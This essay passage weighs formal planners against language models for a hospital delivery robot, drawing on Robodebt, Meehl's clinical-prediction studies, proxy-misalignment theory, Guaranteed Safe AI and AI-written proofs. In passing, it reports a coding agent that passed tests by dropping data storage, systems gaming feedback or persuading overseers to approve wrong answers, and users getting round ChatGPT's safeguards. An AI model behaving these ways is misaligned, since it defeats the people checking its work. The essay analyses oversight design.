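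A second model from another company can help a hospital catch the first model's errors only if the two make different mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) distinguishes common errors, which different models share, from idiosyncratic ones. It cites Kim and colleagues, who found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers. If the second model were just as accurate and erred independently, it would repeat about 0.1 of the 100 errors on average. If 60% of the errors were common, it would repeat at least 60.

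### A rule that averaged people's pay

In the example, *m* is given, but in a real organisation it depends on whether anyone inspects the rule and what they do when they find something wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large *m* can become even for a rule that can be stated in one sentence, although the scheme involved neither a planner nor a language model.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only what employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread a person's yearly pay evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and asked them to explain any difference. If they couldn't, the agency demanded money back.

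Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The averaging rule therefore assigns them A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing.

A Royal Commission, a form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of its overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a chapter-by-chapter summary. They give this history:

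| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In an internal analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. |
| September 2016 | The scheme went fully online and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. |
| January 2017 | 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had reviewed. |
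| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled an averaged debt unlawful. The agency didn't appeal, and went on averaging. |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's rules and concluded that they matched the law. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that the law did not permit averaging. Nobody had it finalised or acted on it. |
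| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged pay alone could not establish a debt. |
| November 2019 | The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged pay. |

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* dates the first legal warning to November 2014, before the pilots began. According to Services Australia, the scheme then ran under four successive names until late 2019. Somebody had therefore detected the error before it harmed anyone, but it still affected hundreds of thousands of people. In the break-even calculation, *m* has to include every case up to the error's correction, not just those before its discovery.

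The rule was easy to read, but several things kept people from correcting it. The government expected large savings, and officials removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing this proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman inspected the rules, but comparing them with the law required a sound reading of the law, and officials gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of why the 2014 warning no longer applied.

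The recipients were best placed to notice the error because they knew when they had worked, but the debt notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the amounts. People who successfully challenged a debt before the tribunal won only their own cases, and the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends giving independent experts access to the rules behind automated decisions, and considering a body with the power to audit them. In other words, somebody with a reason to object and the power to be heard has to be able to read the rule. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

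Robodebt is strong evidence that people won't necessarily correct an error soon just because they can read it, but it does not show that scattered errors would have been better. Because all the debts depended on one rule, one legal conclusion undermined all of them, and the government could identify whom to repay. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. If thousands of debts had been wrong for unrelated reasons, somebody would have had to examine them one by one.

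A number of people died by suicide after the scheme had raised debts against them, and the Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men. Those deaths belong under the fifth measure, and neither refunds nor correcting the rule could make up for them.

The scheme also replaced people who might have noticed exceptions. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each recipient and, where necessary, asking employers for details. A language model might have done some of this work and flagged that a person had been unemployed all winter. But officials who wanted the savings could have told the model to average income anyway, and it might have done so.

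### The broken leg

A language model can do better than a fixed rule only if it recognises the cases that the rule leaves out. Psychologists have studied the same question about human experts since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts' judgments with formulas that combine a few facts in a fixed way. Meehl saw one clear way for an expert to improve on a formula, which was to notice an important fact that it omits. A formula might be very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the formula, and countless other rare facts could matter as much. The flooded corridor is the same kind of exception for the planner.

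Formulas have generally done well against experts. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. But these comparisons don't settle whether an expert should overrule the formula in broken-leg cases, because an expert who predicts worse overall could still know when to do so.

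In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies that tested this directly by showing experts a formula's answer and letting them depart from it. In one study, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians managed 58% on their own and 75% when they also saw the formula's answer, so they would have done better to accept it every time. The few other studies of this kind pointed the same way. The clinicians overrode the formula too often, and more of their overrides were wrong than right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought experts might gain an advantage by overriding formulas more sparingly, but nobody had tested this adequately.

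Robustness, then, helps only if the component can tell real exceptions from imagined ones. How well it must do so depends on what each mistake costs. Letting a model override a planner reduces harm if

*e* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C*

where *e* is the share of cases that are real exceptions, *h* is the share of these that the model catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary cases that it mistakes for exceptions. *B* is the harm that a right override prevents, and *C* is the harm that a wrong one causes.

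Suppose 1% of deliveries are real exceptions and the model catches 60% of them. If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, overrides do more good than harm only if the model misjudges fewer than about 0.6% of ordinary deliveries. If a wrong override does a hundredth as much harm, that limit rises to about 60%. The agents in Kraishan's experiment treated correct results as problems in more than a quarter of cases. If every such alarm led to an override, that rate would be far too high under the first assumption but acceptable under the second.

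A needless detour around a dry corridor delays the robot by two minutes, while driving into a flood ruins the robot and the medicine. Overseers can therefore tolerate many imagined exceptions from a model that overrides only to stop, ask or take a safe detour, but not from one that overrides a ban on entering a building site. The clinicians' studies mostly counted how many judgments were right, so they don't reflect this difference.

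### From clinicians to language models

The evidence on clinicians applies only partly to planners. The formulas in those studies had usually performed well on real cases, whereas an engineer writes a planner's rules by hand and may never compare them with outcomes. The studies therefore support tested formulas, but not explicit rules in general. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, was explicit but had failed the agency's own analysis.

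The clinicians often had the same information as the formula but combined it less well. A robot's language model may have information that the planner lacks, such as a camera image of water. Noticing water is also a different task from weighing a dozen test scores, and human experts might do it well too. The model is therefore better placed than the clinicians were, at least when it overrides the planner because of something it can observe.

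Clinicians who mistakenly see an exception to a rule do so separately, whereas a shiny floor that looks wet to one copy of a model will probably look wet to every copy in every hospital. People can also feed a language model a false exception in writing, as the airline customers did when they made up stories to get a cancellation.

But an overseer can learn more about a model than about a clinician. Before giving the model any authority, a hospital can test it on thousands of recorded deliveries, with and without real exceptions, and count its right and wrong overrides. The hospital can also require the model to name the fact behind each override and have a sensor or a person check it, much as an audit can check each action a gate blocks. They could check a claim that there is water on the floor, but not a claim that a patient's case "seems special".

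### When each error is worse

The planner's repeated error is worse for overseers when it affects many cases before anyone corrects it. This is likely when the error is silent, when the people it harms can't see the rule, or when those who could change the rule benefit from leaving it alone. It is also likely when a language model writes a new specification for every task, because correcting one specification doesn't correct the next. The planner's error is also worse when the first case does irreversible harm, unless the language model would be at least as likely to cause that harm.

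The language model's scattered errors are worse for overseers than the planner's repeated ones when a hospital uses the same rules for years, finds faults within a few cases and can repair the damage. They are also worse when the model wrongly treats many cases as exceptions and acts on them in ways that are hard to reverse. If the model's errors cluster, the hospital faces repeated harm, as it would with the planner, but the cause is harder to correct.

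Both sets of conditions can occur in the same hospital. Its rule about cold changes little from year to year, and a label that changes colour soon reveals a fault, so the planner's errors there should be less serious. But its corridors change daily, and a robot can ruin itself and its cargo the first time it enters a flood, so the planner's errors may well be more serious there.

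## Does the answer change as AI systems become more capable?

A hospital will have to weigh these errors again as planners and language models improve. The improvements don't all favour giving the same system the final say. Faster search doesn't help a planner account for a flood that its model leaves out, and as a language model makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may become harder to spot.

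### Planning skill

For years, the simplest reason to prefer a planner was that language models couldn't plan. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether this is still true. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Some tasks had up to 477 blocks to restack and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models received the same PDDL files as the planners and couldn't use tools. The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string and repeated the test.

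| Planner or model | Tasks solved out of 360 | Tasks solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scrambling the names shows how far a model relies on what it knows about blocks and trucks rather than on the rules in the file. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the lower scores on such tests as confirmation that models plan with world knowledge rather than symbolic search. That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1, which lost two fifths of its solved tasks, much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 14 of 245. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the scrambled names, for instance identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its grid. But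 it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so familiarity probably explains little of its score.

Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about preparing snacks for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Results also depend on the model. In the comparison by Nukapotula and colleagues, language models that planned directly solved none of the Blocksworld tasks with misleading or random names. In tests of *PDDLCoder* with DeepSeek v4 Flash, direct planning beat every system other than *PDDLCoder* that translated the task for a formal planner, but this ranking did not always hold for other models. A hospital would therefore have to test its own model on its own deliveries.

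These results remove most of the argument from skill when the specification is complete and any valid plan will do. Planners still have a decisive advantage when the hospital needs the cheapest possible plan. The results don't weaken the argument from auditability, which doesn't depend on planners being better at planning. The researchers ran every plan from a model through VAL and counted only those that passed. Without a validator, nobody would have known which of Gemini's answers were the 245 valid ones. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, far too many for a person to check reliably by reading. People therefore depend more on a validator as models' plans get longer, even though they have less need for a planner.

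A system can also be both skilled and auditable. *GenePlan* (2026) has a language model write and improve one program for all the tasks in a domain. Its score for each task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the plan found, so a plan that costs 10 when the best costs 8 scores 0.8. An unsolved task scores 0. The programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit and 0.64 for GPT-4o reasoning through each plan. An engineer can rerun and edit such a program, although mistakes in it are probably harder to find than mistakes in a short PDDL rule.

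### What a stronger optimizer does with a gap

More computing power lets a planner search the same file more thoroughly. Suppose the hospital's file gives the time needed for each stretch of corridor but has no rule barring robots from the isolation ward, where patients have weak immune systems. A weak planner finds a route along the main corridor that takes 200 seconds. A stronger one finds a shortcut through the isolation ward that takes 140. The missing rule did no harm until the planner was good enough to find the shortcut.

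Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about, such as speed and safety. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that mentions only some of these attributes. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy always rewards more of each attribute it mentions.
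- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always gain some of one by giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps optimizing the same proxy as far as it can.

If the robot's optimization settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

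Their example is a system that chooses what people see in an online feed. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can fall below zero. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If the system treats the two measured scores alike and the two unmeasured ones alike, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system can still improve its proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who stopped watching when the total reached 20 would have thought the proxy was working.

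The loss can be far larger if the neglected attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show exactly when it has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of overall utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute in them can rise or fall without limit. The robot can then push utility down to any level if the floor under any neglected attribute is low enough.

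For example, suppose the hospital values speed *x* and quiet *y* equally, so utility is *x* + *y*, and the two compete so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 2. Both start at 0. The robot's objective includes only speed.

| How far quiet can fall | Speed the robot reaches | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| −3 | 0.91 | −2.09 |
| −10 | 1.00 | −9.00 |

Speed can never rise above 1, but the robot keeps sacrificing quiet for smaller and smaller gains.

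The theorem doesn't apply directly to a single delivery, because a planner stops once it has a valid plan, or an optimal one. It fits better if the hospital rewards faster deliveries month after month and never changes the objective. A gate helps by raising the minimum level an attribute can fall to. For example, a rule against entering the isolation ward limits the harm there however strong the optimizer is, but someone has to anticipate that harm to write the rule.

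This problem isn't specific to planners. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that passed its tests and made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. A language model has surely read that databases are supposed to store data, so background knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will protect what its instructions leave out, which is a problem for premise R3.

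Even a small mistake in an objective can give the highest score to behaviour the designers didn't want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that treat a step toward a goal as partly valuable in itself. Suppose a delivery earns the robot 1,000 points and takes 100 minutes, which is 10 points a minute. If the designers also award 50 points for every minute the robot waits at the ward's door with medicine, the highest-scoring robot never hands anything over. A weakly trained robot might still make deliveries because it hasn't learned that waiting scores more.

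Stronger optimization therefore counts against giving the final say to any component that pursues a fixed, incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regularly changing the proxy objective in response to the current state can, in theory, keep producing value for the person. This supports auditability, since people can change a written objective more predictably than a trained model's behaviour. But the corrections have to keep pace with the system. A monthly review may come too late if a stronger system does in an hour what used to take a month.

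### Rarer errors and weaker overseers

A more capable language model should make fewer errors, which favours giving it the final say. How much harm this prevents depends on how many of the remaining errors people catch. Suppose an older model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 deliveries and staff catch 900 of them in time, so 100 do harm. A newer model makes only 100 errors, but they are subtler and staff catch only 20, so 80 do harm. The newer model makes 90% fewer errors, but the number of harmful deliveries falls by only 20%.

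Rare errors also take longer to measure. If a model errs once in 1,000 deliveries, it has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000, so 3,000 deliveries without an error are good evidence that the true rate is lower. To show that a model errs less than once in 100,000 deliveries, the hospital would need about 300,000 without an error. At 100,000 deliveries a year, that would take three years, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

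In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that a million miles of autonomous driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Testers can also miss problems that the public finds quickly. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

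The hardest errors to catch may be those an overseer lacks the knowledge to recognise. A pharmacist can tell that a robot has gone to the wrong ward. But if a model recommends an unusual dose and gives a fluent explanation involving six other drugs, the pharmacist may not know whether it has found an exception or made a mistake. A more capable model can write a more convincing explanation in either case. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback may score well by taking control of the feedback rather than doing what people want. Persuading an overseer to approve a wrong answer would be a milder version of this.

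Formal checks are useful when people can't judge the quality of an AI system's plan themselves. A beginner at chess can't tell whether a grandmaster's strange move is brilliant, but can check that every move was legal and that the game ended in checkmate. Similarly, a hospital can use a validator to check that every step of a 1,729-step plan is allowed and that the plan reaches its goal, but not whether the plan is wise.

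Greater capability strengthens the arguments for both the language model and the planner. Models will probably get better at noticing floods and wrong readings, while a faster search won't help a planner with situations outside its specification. But as people become less able to judge a model's decisions directly, they have more reason to want rules that a simple program can enforce.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

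Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to go further and provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The certificate may be a proof that harm cannot occur or an upper limit on its probability.

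Some researchers don't think testing alone can justify enough confidence in highly capable AI systems, and they compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

In the hospital, the world model would cover the robot, the corridors, the lift and the temperature of the medicine. The specification might require that medicine never gets warm. The language model could propose any plan, but the verifier would check each one before the robot moved. The verifier would have a veto, as the gates did, but would use a richer description of the world.

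In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues that such proposals "haven't actually solved the problem" but have moved it into the world model, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses verifying large language models themselves, since even a small one has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

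Critics add that existing proofs about machines mostly concern their software. Proving that a spacecraft's landing program has no design errors doesn't prove that the craft will land. Accurate starting data, such as the hospital's list of open corridors, can also be harder to get than a model of how things change.

Defenders agree that nobody can prove much about a large model's parameters, so their verifier checks the plan instead of the model that produced it. They also reply that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could happen. They call such a model a sound overapproximation.

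Suppose a cool pack keeps medicine cold for 30 minutes. The engineer doesn't know how long the robot will wait for the lift today, but assumes the lift never takes more than 20 minutes and the driving never more than five. The trip then takes at most 25 minutes, so the verifier can guarantee the medicine arrives cold.

This answers the objection that guarantees require perfect prediction, but not the one about matching reality. If the lift gets stuck for three hours, the 20-minute limit was wrong and the guarantee fails. The engineer could raise the limit to three hours, but the verifier would reject every delivery that uses the lift. A world model has to be loose enough to be true and precise enough to allow useful work, and in a complicated building it may be impossible for it to be both.

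For this reason, defenders also recommend a monitor and a safer fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. With such a fallback, the robot could call the pharmacy after 20 minutes in the lift, while the medicine is still cold. But the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. McCarthy's rowboat example suggests that nobody can be sure a model does this outside a closed setting.

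The two sides disagree less about narrower uses. One proposal would have required DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders have in mind a more modest version, in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by biosafety experts. That seems feasible, but the knowledge of biology would come from the experts, and the formal part would only check the list. Defenders also accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because no one can formally specify safe conversation, and suggest using it for power grids and supply chains instead.

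Hatfield-Dodds also worries that people won't stay within such limits. Explicit software can't compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best, and anyone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by adding a loop that carries them out. A hospital can forbid this in its own building, but a government would find it much harder to make every powerful AI system work through verifiers.

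### Where the programme stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only with such guarantees.

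In November 2025 the programme cancelled the selection of a team to train specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for projects that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

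In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on mandatory checks has become less likely. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and now hopes to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other verified systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to model physical systems. The change therefore isn't clear evidence that the critics were right, even though a program's world model can be nearly exact and a hospital's can't. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and existing projects on physical systems continue. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do,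 which gives some idea of how much work it takes to describe even one industry. So far, though, the change has brought more investment in proofs about software than in proofs about physical places like a flooded corridor.

### Can AI do the auditing?

Proving things about software now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification has historically taken experts years, which ruled it out for most software.

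The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try every input. A converter turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input below 64 megabytes could cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists three kinds of failure: a crash, a memory error and the violation of an assertion, a condition that the programmers wrote into the code. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

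This is a big gain for the formal side. No team could have read 180 million lines, and none had to, because a small checker can confirm each step. It also largely removes the old objection that formal methods cost too much for ordinary systems. Dalrymple expects proof checkers to be harder for AI systems to cheat than tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those somebody thought to try.

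The question then is who reviews the specifications. In this project, nobody had to decide what each library was for, because "doesn't crash" is a reasonable requirement for almost any program and the existing tests already showed how to run each library. But a program that calculates drug doses could meet this specification and still return the wrong dose every time. The proofs also assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, so they don't automatically cover the same library on an ordinary laptop.

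Claude could prove more where somebody had already written down what a program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression method zlib follows the public standard. Compression has an unusually clear purpose. Lorica describes another project, lean-zip, which proves that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A similar rule for databases, that any data put in can be read back out, would have exposed the agent that stopped storing data. If the engineers had forgotten that rule, an agent could have proved a database correct even though it stored nothing.

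Specifications are clearest in mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement they prove fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line and the definitions it uses, and let Lean check the proof. In a hospital, by contrast, proving that a three-step plan is valid takes almost no work, and nearly all the difficulty is in stating what the hospital wants.

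Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a verification company, which benefits if specifications remain a job for experts, but the experience of others supports their conclusion. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the software company Succinct describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. A mistake in the trusted base, the definitions and assumptions that the checker accepts without checking, made one theorem weaker than the company intended, although Claude had also proved the stronger version. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool to help people review the work.

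### Who reads the specifications?

AI can now produce specifications faster than people can read them. In the expert review of 300 Lean problems, about 7% contained errors after passing automatic checks. If AI agents wrote 10,000 problems of similar quality in a week, more than 700 would be faulty, and a team that could review only 300 would find about 22 of them. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change this, and may make it worse if people mistake "proved" for "reviewed".

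Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the ARIA programme is developing ways to review these. The aim is for AI to point out hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, so that a small team of people can supervise a much larger group of agents. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.

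Such a reviewer could have saved the antibiotics. A language model that read the original delivery rules might have generated the question, "Do any of these medicines need to stay cold?" The pharmacist already knew the answer and would not have needed to trust the model's judgment or understand how it produced the question. An engineer could then have added the rule before the first delivery.

This arrangement uses a language model's background knowledge to improve the planner's file, so it should work better as models learn more. It suits an overseer who is less capable than the model, because the model raises questions a person can answer rather than making decisions a person has to judge afterwards. This favours giving the formal planner the final say, particularly for rules that stay the same for years.

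Asking the overseer is less useful when the overseer doesn't know the answer either. If the model asks whether two rare drugs interact, the pharmacist may have to rely on another model, which may miss the same interaction. The hospital also can't send every question to a person. A model could ask thousands of questions about a single ward, from burst pipes to wet paint, and somebody would have to decide which ones were worth writing a rule for.

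A desk review also can't update the planner about a pipe that burst ten minutes ago. The robot still needs a sensor or a model to check the corridor, and permission to act on what it finds. As models get better at this, more is lost by making them follow an outdated map. But letting them override the rule about cold also becomes riskier as their other decisions get harder for people to judge.
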